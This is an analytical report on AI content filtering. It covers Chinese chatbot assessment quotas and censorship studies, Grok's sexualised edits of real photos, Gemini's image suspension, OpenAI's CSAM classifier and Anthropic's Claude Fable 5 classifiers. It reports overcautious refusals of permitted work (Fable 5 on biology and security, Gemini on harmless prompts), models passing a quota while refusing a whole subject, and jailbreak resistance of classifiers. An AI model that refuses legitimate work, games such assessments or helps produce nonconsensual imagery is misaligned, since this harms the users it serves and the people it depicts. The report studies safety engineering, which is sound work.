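| Refusals of acceptable questions | At most 5% | Binding | Reference appendix |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Bank for testing answers | At least 2,000 questions | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Bank of questions to refuse | At least 500 | Binding | Reference appendix |
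| Bank of questions to answer | At least 500 | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Illegal or unhealthy content in a training source | At most 5% | Binding | Main text |

An assessor samples at least 1,000 questions for the 90% test and at least 300 from each refusal bank. The 2024 document required separate 90% results from human reviewers, keywords and a classifier. The newer standard requires one 90% result from human reviewers and one from technical tools such as keywords and classifiers.

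The newer standard, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps every number in the table but puts most of them in an appendix headed "for reference", which makes them look less binding. The T in GB/T also marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory. But a company still has to pass the assessment that the Interim Measures require, and the standard was written to support that process, so ignoring its numbers would be risky. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, considers it unclear how far the stricter parts can be enforced when Chinese AI companies compete so intensely.

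TC260 originally told providers to take measures such as suspending a user's service after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. Under the newer standard, providers can set their own limits if they announce them. The question banks must also cover every language and type of media that a service supports, and models that run on a user's own device must check their output against a keyword library.

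The numbers make it possible to grade the test, but they don't define "harming the national image". The company has to write the questions on that subject and its own criteria for judging the answers. Under the 2024 document it could also carry out the assessment itself, with at least three responsible managers signing the report. A cautious company will therefore try to guess what the regulator would object to. The regulator also runs its own checks. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised teams that audited how models answered politically sensitive questions.

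### Passing the test while failing a subject

A model can meet these quotas and still be useless on one subject. Suppose a company has a bank of 500 questions that its model should answer, and 20 of them, the minimum, are about Chinese history. The model refuses all 20 and answers the other 480. If an assessor draws 300 questions at random, the expected number of history questions is

300 × 20 / 500 = 12

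The model refuses 12 of the 300 questions, or 4%. The limit is 5%, or 15 refusals, so the model passes even though it refuses every question about history. A sample could by chance include 16 or more history questions, and the model would then fail, but this would happen only about 5% of the time.

The 90% pass mark makes the test even more lenient. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank cover a risk such as ethnic hatred, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave a forbidden answer to every question on three such risks would fail about 75 questions, well below the 100 failures allowed.

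The samples are too small for regulators to set a separate refusal limit for each subject. With 12 history questions, a single refusal would put the rate at 8%. The question banks would have to be several times larger before a 5% limit on each subject made sense.

The scoring also favours answers that repeat the government's position. Such answers do well on both tests because they aren't refusals and are unlikely to contain a listed risk. For an ordinary chatbot, a refusal counts as a success on the 90% test because it contains no forbidden content, and only the 5% limit prevents a company from refusing nearly everything. The standards call for accuracy, but describe it as conforming to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and set no pass mark for it.

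### How often Chinese models refuse or distort

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five from the United States. They took 145 questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. They asked each model each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60%, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

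Some answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts of a correct answer. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models measured. BaiChuan refused most often but was completely inaccurate only 8% of the time, so ranking models by refusals alone would overlook DeepSeek's inaccurate answers. Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

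Training data could explain part of the gap. If Chinese censors have removed a subject from the web, a model trained on Chinese text may know little about it. State media also affect foreign models. A study in *Nature* found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated Chinese media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10% (reported in Fortune, 2026).

Two of Pan and Xu's comparisons suggest that training data isn't the whole explanation. Switching from Chinese to English changed each model's refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. A company required to refuse forbidden questions and answer acceptable ones would produce this pattern. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least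 often, though its academic origins may be the reason. Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove that regulation caused the differences. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

Newer tests still show the gap, but its size depends heavily on what researchers count. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, describes a test by the German company Aleph Alpha on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

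CAISI, the US government body that tested Anthropic's classifiers, found a much smaller problem using a narrower measure. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. Those figures wouldn't necessarily include refusals or vague answers. CAISI also has an interest in the result. Its parent agency, NIST, announced the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI".

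Much of the filtering in Chinese takes the form of vague answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models and found that they deflected, for example by directing the user to official channels, in 23% of their political answers in Chinese but only 2% of those in English. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore make these models look more open in Chinese than they are.

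Refusal rates can also overstate censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but some apparent refusals came from models that lacked information about the person. It also found that Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, and that Google's Gemini app had a high refusal rate in every language because of its safety filters.

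Chinese models also differ from one another. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and the model answered "Yes" and listed the evidence. The problem also extends beyond Chinese models. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested models with requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* warns that many major models may be spreading restrictions that particular governments want.

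### Retracted answers and downloadable weights

Someone who downloads a Chinese model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) gets the refusals trained into the model but not the filters that run on the company's servers.

Filters on the server cause the retractions. On November 17, 2026, researchers asked DeepSeek's app in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The app displayed the model's reasoning, which summarised reports of closed accounts and mentioned a government campaign against "extreme feminism". The app then replaced this text with a single line saying that the subject was beyond its scope. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) confirms that the campaign was real, so in this case the filter removed accurate information. In this small test of six questions and nine models, run on one night, text disappeared twice.

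Ablove and colleagues measured such blocking more systematically in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, then asked each of the 240 versions five times. They also recorded the data passing between server and browser, which let them see text users never saw. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These figures don't include refusals by the models themselves, so Doubao isn't necessarily more open.

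Prompt checks were very consistent. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi blocked the same prompts in all five attempts, including a question in Chinese about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Output checks varied much more, probably because the model wrote a different answer each time. In 349 cases, a service blocked at least one answer to a question, but it blocked the answer in all five attempts in only 29 of them.

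Web search may make an output block more likely. Not counting prompts it had already blocked, DeepSeek answered 88% of questions when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. Search results can bring forbidden material into an answer, but questions on current politics may also be more likely to trigger a search.

DeepSeek and Qwen usually sent most of an answer to the user's device before the output filter removed it. In one case, Qwen sent a complete reply naming Xi Jinping as China's leader, then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

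Pan and Xu observed a broader stop on Ernie Bot. After certain prompts, it suggested changing the topic and opened a new conversation. The old conversation disappeared from the chat history, so the user lost both the answer and the record of the question.

Downloading the weights removes these filters, but not the model's own tendency to censor. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored but three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these prompts it skipped the reasoning, and 97.3% of its answers were stock statements of the official position, while 2.7% were refusals. The team kept only prompts that R1 had censored, so these figures show how it censors but not how often.

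Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects and found that an American model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts were harmful requests that only happened to mention China, so the set was of little use for measuring political censorship.

R1 sometimes includes information in its reasoning that it leaves out of its final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 99 topics with the most censored articles in an archive of deleted Chinese web pages. For nearly all of them, R1's reasoning contained more words related to the topic than its final answer did.

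The quotas would encourage this preference for stock answers over refusals, since stock answers don't count toward the 5% limit on refusals. No study has shown that DeepSeek trained R1 with the quotas in mind, and the stock answers could also come from its training data. Ablove et al. and Naseh et al. used different questions and different DeepSeek models, so their results can't show how much of the app's filtering comes from each layer.

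Anyone with the weights can also change them. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have altered R1 so that it answers political questions while performing about as well on other tasks. Most people won't, and a business that builds a product on the unaltered weights may unknowingly pass on the restrictions. Newer models have this problem too. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI* that Alibaba's free Qwen model had "no memory of Tiananmen Square".

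### Stated reasons, censorship and predictability

The Interim Measures' stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights. In them, the government also promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation that gives development and security equal weight. TC260 also cites longer-term dangers, telling providers to watch for models that could deceive humans, copy themselves or help create biological weapons.

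Many of these rules are easy to defend. Most of the 31 risks have nothing to do with protecting the government, and many people outside China would want a chatbot to avoid defaming people or leaking private data. Critics object mainly to the rules on risks listed under socialist values. Pan and Xu define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies are compelled to carry out. By that definition, these rules are censorship, whatever their purpose.

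Chatbots can also make censorship harder to notice. Users can tell when a website is blocked, but a censored chatbot still replies, and its reply may be wrong. Pan and Xu argue that this does the most harm to people who know little about a subject, because they are asking in order to learn. Censorship can also affect ordinary requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

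Supporters of detailed standards can reply that vague rules would be worse. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says TC260-003 sets a clear standard for the assessment under Article 17. A company knows how many questions it needs and what score it must reach. Without a limit on refusals, the safest policy would be to refuse anything remotely political, but a service that did so would fail the 5% limit. Chinese companies also helped draft the tests, including Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business for both documents and DeepSeek for the newer one.

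This argument holds for the scores but is much weaker for content. The list of risks to socialist values ends with a catch-all for any other content the law prohibits, and a company may have to add new keywords every week. Alibaba can build a political category into Qwen3Guard, but it can't be sure that the regulator will prohibit the same political content next month.

Users have even less certainty, because the standards don't require a company to publish its keywords or question banks, or to tell users which of the 31 risks an answer contained. The Interim Measures do require every provider to offer a way to complain, explain the process and set a time limit for replies. Many of the American services that Gao and colleagues studied did not make all of this clear. But a user who complains about an answer that disappeared may not know which rule it was judged to break.

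## Image generators: Grok and Gemini

Image generators need different filters from chatbots, because the words of a request may reveal little about the picture. A request to change someone's clothes could come from a person planning an outfit or from someone harassing a stranger. The difficulty has grown as generators have become able to edit photographs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), for example, covers a model that can transform uploaded images. Two companies have had to restrict their generators after public complaints. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, undressed real people in photographs, and Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images.

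### How a service checks a picture

A service usually checks the prompt and any uploaded photograph first, then checks the finished image before showing it. The delay from these checks matters less than it does for streamed text, because users already expect to wait several seconds for an image.

One way to check the finished image is to compare it with learned concepts. An image encoder, a model trained on pictures and their captions, turns the image into a list of numbers called a vector. Pictures with similar content get similar vectors. The filter then measures how close the image's vector x is to the vector c of each forbidden concept:

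similarity = (x · c) / (|x| × |c|)

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction, and the filter blocks the image if the value passes the threshold for that concept. Stable Diffusion, an open image model released in August 2022, came with an early checker of this kind. It compared each picture with 17 concepts and replaced any match with a black image. A match with any of three additional concepts, all related to children, made the other thresholds slightly stricter. The checker covered sexual content but not violence, and anyone running the model on their own computer could remove the checker.

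Services can also look for known illegal files. Software reduces each image to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of material that investigators have verified. Meta's PDQ, one of the tools listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, produces a 256-bit hash. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, while a resized copy differs from the original in only a few, so false matches are rare. Hash matching can stop someone from uploading a known abuse image for editing, but it can't recognise a picture the generator has just made, because newly created material can't match an existing hash, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out.

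A vision model, which can answer questions about a picture, is the most flexible option. It can read the prompt and compare the original photograph with the result, which the other two methods don't do. But it takes more computing power, and companies may not use one for every kind of harm. According to OpenAI's developer notes, its moderation model checks for harassment only in text.

### What Grok's editing feature allowed

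On December 29, 2025, xAI's social network, X, introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. A user could reply to someone else's post and tell Grok how to change the photograph in it, and Grok's account would publish the result in the same thread. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how this differed from earlier abuse. Someone who wanted a fake intimate image previously had to find a tool, supply a photograph, generate the image privately and then publish it elsewhere. X put the tool next to the photographs, and generating an image also published it. Any filter had to work before the image appeared, because strangers could see and copy it immediately afterwards.

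Demand surged on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

### How many images were sexualised

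The three main estimates come from Conger and her colleagues, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), and Bouchaud (2026). Bouchaud's estimate appears in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research organisation AI Forensics.

| Estimate | Images analysed | Dates | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | A vision model, with a manual check of 100 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
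| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | Two AI models, with a manual check of a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | AI-assisted analysis of a random sample | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days |

The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. The Times counted only women. CCDH included men and children, and it treated any picture of a person in swimwear as sexualised, so a holiday photograph that Grok had only brightened would count. CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or prompts or determined consent, according to Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its estimate of 3 million sexualised pictures may therefore include some that the people in them wanted. Even the Times's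 more cautious figure comes to about 200,000 images a day.

The estimate for children depends on far fewer observations. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that seemed to show children, and scaled this up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period, a total reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

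A count of 101 in the sample gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from chance variation alone, before allowing for mistakes about age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). But 23,300 is the middle of the range, not the minimum, and CCDH's category is broader than most legal definitions of CSAM, so the true number of illegal images could be much lower.

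### The restrictions and how well they worked

By January 3, Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X imposed the first restriction, limiting Grok's image generation on the network to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images (Futurism, 2026).

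On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, understood this ban to apply only in places where such images are illegal. The ban also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images in private.

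X could have switched off photo editing on December 31 and restored it once a filter was ready. Users would have been unable to make harmless edits for a few weeks, but that seems minor compared with the hundreds of thousands of sexualised images the feature was producing each day.

Early checks found gaps in the new ban. About a week after X announced it, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still fulfilled some for similar clothing, according to the Times. The ban also did nothing about pictures already online. Holyrood reported that CCDH could still open 29 of its 101 images of children on January 15.

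Fontana and colleagues ran the largest test. X had refused their request for data, so they sampled public conversations from February 19 to March 27, after both restrictions. They analysed 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. A vision model flagged 2,643 of these as explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok had fulfilled. One person then reviewed every flag and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks.

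Some abusive images were clearly still getting past the ban. The difference between 65% of images and 3% doesn't measure how much the ban reduced abuse, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok had fulfilled, whereas CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear. Without comparable data from before January 14, the study can't show how much the restrictions helped.

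Its figures give some idea of how a vision model would perform as a live filter. If the reviewer was right about every flag and the model missed very little, 42% of the filter's blocks would have been mistaken, and it would have blocked about 2.3% of acceptable images. That rate is too high for a final decision, but the model could work as the first stage of a cascade like Anthropic's, followed by a stricter check.

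Many users reached a sexualised image through a series of small edits, each of which might look harmless alone. A filter that compares each new picture only with the previous one would miss the overall change, so it also needs to compare it with the original photograph. Nine users were responsible for about a fifth of the confirmed cases (conversations involving roughly 310 images). Suspending their accounts early could have prevented many of these cases with little effect on other users.

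In June 2026, dozens of sexual deepfakes showing celebrities and an elected American politician were also still accessible on Grok's own website, according to a Wired investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### Why a filter can't see consent

A swimwear model might ask Grok to show her in a different bikini, and a stranger might make the same request with the same photograph. The two images could be identical, but the model's request is ordinary work while the stranger's is abuse. The difference depends on who asked and what the woman agreed to, which can't be seen in the image.

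The surrounding conversation gives some clues. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok for any purpose came from someone other than the original poster. But the poster isn't necessarily the person in the photograph, and a friend may have permission to edit it. Fontana and colleagues looked at wording instead, and found that users presented themselves as the person in the picture in 57 of 1,526 cases and referred to someone else in the other 1,469. They stress that this is only a proxy, since anyone can write "me" under a stranger's photograph. If a service accepted such claims, abusers would quickly learn to make them.

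The safest rule for a public service is probably to refuse sexualised edits of any identifiable real person, with or without consent. If all 57 first-person requests were genuine and all the others were abusive, this rule would have blocked 57 acceptable edits and 1,469 harmful ones, a precision of about 96%. Adults could not use the service to make such pictures of themselves, though they could use a private tool that verified their identity.

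This rule removes the question of consent, but someone still has to decide what counts as sexualised and whether a picture shows a real person. Three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations and disagreed about some of them (kappa of about 0.73). They sometimes couldn't tell whether the person was real, or whether the original and edited images showed the same person.

### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

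Malaysia and Indonesia both blocked Grok in January without waiting for X to fix the feature. Malaysia's nationwide restriction took effect on January 12, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). A national block doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, but it is a crude emergency stop because it removes the whole chatbot, including its uses for translation or fact-checking.

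TechSpot listed France, India, Australia and Brazil among the countries investigating. In the UK, the online safety regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. Three days later it welcomed the new restrictions but kept the investigation open. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue. Ofcom warned X again in October, this time about illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

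The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one it rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle wrote on December 3, 2026 that the outcome of the investigation could shape the law's future. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had yet to enforce the existing ones.

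In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in late November. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports their claim that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users and misled consumers about its safety. No court has tested that claim yet. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued, and one says abusers used her school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

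### Google's suspension of images of people

Google had ordered a much broader stop two years earlier, over a much less serious harm. In February 2024, weeks after Google added image generation to Gemini, users shared pictures in which it depicted German soldiers from 1943 as Black and Asian. It had made similar mistakes with America's founding fathers. On February 22, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

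Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google began restoring the feature at the end of August 2024, starting with paying users.

The dispute was partly about accuracy and partly about values. A request for a picture of a doctor has no single correct answer. A model that always draws a white man repeats a bias in its training pictures, while one that varies the result follows a choice by its developers that some users will dislike. A request for the signers of the Declaration of Independence does have a correct answer, because historians know who they were. Google took a policy that was reasonable for the first kind of request and wrongly applied it to the second.

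An ordinary output filter wouldn't have caught these mistakes. A picture of a Black man in eighteenth-century clothes is unobjectionable by itself and inaccurate only as an answer to certain requests. The filter would have to compare the image with the request and the historical record, and estimate how much freedom the user wanted, since a fantasy writer might well want a Viking queen who never existed.

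Google's stop was much easier to enforce than xAI's restriction, because software can detect whether a picture contains a person far more reliably than whether it sexualises a real one. But the stop also blocked a great many harmless pictures for six months, and it didn't settle how Gemini should portray people. It gave Google time to change the model without publishing more mistakes, which was a good reason for a stop but hardly required six months.

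Complaints about Gemini returned in 2026. The AI Downside's blog post *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), which draws largely on user forums, reports that an August update blocked harmless creative writing but that one user's tests still produced explicit images.

### OpenAI's tool for detecting child abuse images

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM, even if nobody has seen the image before. A separate signal indicates whether AI may have generated the image. Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting hotline, helped train and test the classifier.

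Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so a company can't just collect examples to train a classifier. Some developers avoid the problem by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator. As Tech Policy Press explains, this approach can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases so that OpenAI could train its classifier on confirmed examples.

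OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM detection tool would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing one while finding about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, raising precision from 10% to about 19%. Human reviewers would see far fewer innocent family photographs.

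Results from outside companies vary. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image models, confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, while invideo AI, a video company, banned users in a quarter of flagged cases. These rates are not directly comparable, because a ban is a different measure from a confirmed image and abuse may be more common on one service than on the other.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the tool detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It therefore missed abuse of Black children two and a half to four times as often. They praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, since no other developer of such classifiers has done so. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which makes free safety software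 and connected it to OpenAI's tool at launch. ROOST also says that the classifier is weaker on the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

Despite these errors, a ban on CSAM is much easier to enforce than a ban on "offensive" images. US federal law, for example, covers images of sexually explicit conduct involving anyone under 18, including computer-generated images that viewers can't distinguish from images of a real child. Reviewers can still disagree about someone's age, but they all answer the same question. A child can't consent, so the filter doesn't need to check whether the subject agreed. NCMEC can confirm examples, share hashes and receive reports from every company. No comparable body could verify that a cartoon about religion is offensive, because people who understand it may still disagree.

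A legal ban alone doesn't make images easy to filter. Many countries ban intimate images of adults made without consent, as well as CSAM, but a filter can't detect whether an adult consented. The CSAM definition works better for filtering because most of its criteria are visible in the image.

Attempts to find abuse material justify penalties that few people would accept for a merely tasteless request. When ChatGPT detects such an attempt, OpenAI now removes the conversation, shows a warning with sources of help and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to permanent closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

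Even for CSAM, the legal boundary is less settled when images are artificial. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* warns that lawmakers drafted many CSAM statutes before synthetic media existed, and asks American states to clarify that these laws cover generated and digitally altered images. Until they do, the same image may be clearly illegal under federal law but of uncertain legality under state law.

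## Claude Fable 5: broad filters and a worldwide suspension

A cybersecurity filter can't tell from the text of a request whether the user is entitled to make it, much as a photograph doesn't show whether its subject consented. An engineer testing her employer's network and a criminal breaking into it may type the same words. Anthropic therefore deliberately blocked a lot of harmless work when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days after the release, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals, and the company suspended access for all users.

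Fable 5 was the first model of its class that the general public could use. An earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so in April Anthropic gave it only to selected security teams and companies that run critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic released a new model under two names. Glasswing partners received it without the cybersecurity filters as Claude Mythos 5, and everyone else received it with them as Claude Fable 5.

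### What the filters covered

Anthropic's launch announcement describes classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

The cybersecurity classifiers covered every stage of an attack, including scouting a target and moving through its network. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It no longer trusted that approach, because it worried that well-funded groups would use the model for dangerous research and because models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, and they beat specialised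 protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill might help someone design a harmful virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had more precise filters. In August, the company estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and said it had preferred to let people in other fields start using the model.

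Testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before they were widely used. It also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

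A single fallback is a minor inconvenience. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude reruns the blocked request on an Opus model and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not work for long, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

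The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, saved memories and web search results. A user can therefore lose access to Fable 5 partway through a task because of a document someone else wrote.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless by setting a low threshold for blocking. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

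In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
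| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, fixing known flaws | Allow, although some requests will fall within the margin |

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives harmful requests scores of 0.6 or more, and the company sets the threshold at 0.3, so the margin runs from 0.3 to 0.6. A user then finds wording that lowers scores by 0.2. A request that would have scored 0.45 now scores 0.25 and gets through, but it was probably harmless. A harmful request falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the filter still blocks it. With a threshold of 0.55, the same wording would have let the harmful request through. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 0.5 would get that request past either threshold.

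Broad filters make jailbreaks harder to interpret. Someone who gets a blocked request past the filter has found a real fault, but may have reached only material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. An outsider can't easily tell how much more the fault would let through. The government's order in June led to an argument over this question.

### Five per cent of sessions

According to Anthropic, the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. The share of individual requests was probably much smaller, because one flag is enough for a whole session to count. If every request has the same probability p of a flag, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is

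1 − (1 − p)^n

Assuming 20 requests per session and a 5% chance per session,

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.0026

That is 0.26%, or about one request in 390. For sessions of five requests, p would be about 1%, and for sessions of 100, about 0.05%.

Flags aren't independent, because a student revising virology will probably set off the filter several times in one evening. If each affected session had five flags among its 20 requests, the filter would act on 1.25% of all requests.

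Opus, the weaker model, can answer a larger share of requests than the filter flags, because the conversation stays on Opus after a flag. If a session of 20 requests has one flag at a random point, Opus answers an average of 10.5 of them, including the flagged one. If 5% of sessions were affected and users didn't switch back, Opus would answer about 2.6% of all requests, roughly ten times the share that the filter flagged.

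None of these averages shows who bears the burden. Suppose 3% of sessions involve biology or security work and the filter acts in all of them, while it acts in only 2% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 2% = 4.94%

Anthropic could truthfully report a rate under 5% even if the filter interrupted a biologist in every session, while most users hardly noticed it. The real filter seems to have been nearly this uneven. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, cites a finding by the testing company Vals AI that Fable 5 refused almost 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

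Anthropic's count of false positives can also leave out this burden. In its August post, the company defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope, and it includes virology in that scope. The filter could therefore block a vaccine researcher all day without any of those blocks counting as false positives.

### Two scores for one model

Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. One let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and the other counted each refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

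The gap of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus then got right. If Opus got about nine in ten of those questions right, the filter had stopped roughly 40% of a test on ordinary academic science. Because Vals AI's overall index averages many kinds of work, it dropped only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The effect on long tasks was harder to measure. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, reported that the filter interfered with about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching models midway. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus had taken over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't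 cleanly measure the effect of switching.

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the questions in its reasoning test private. It declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days.

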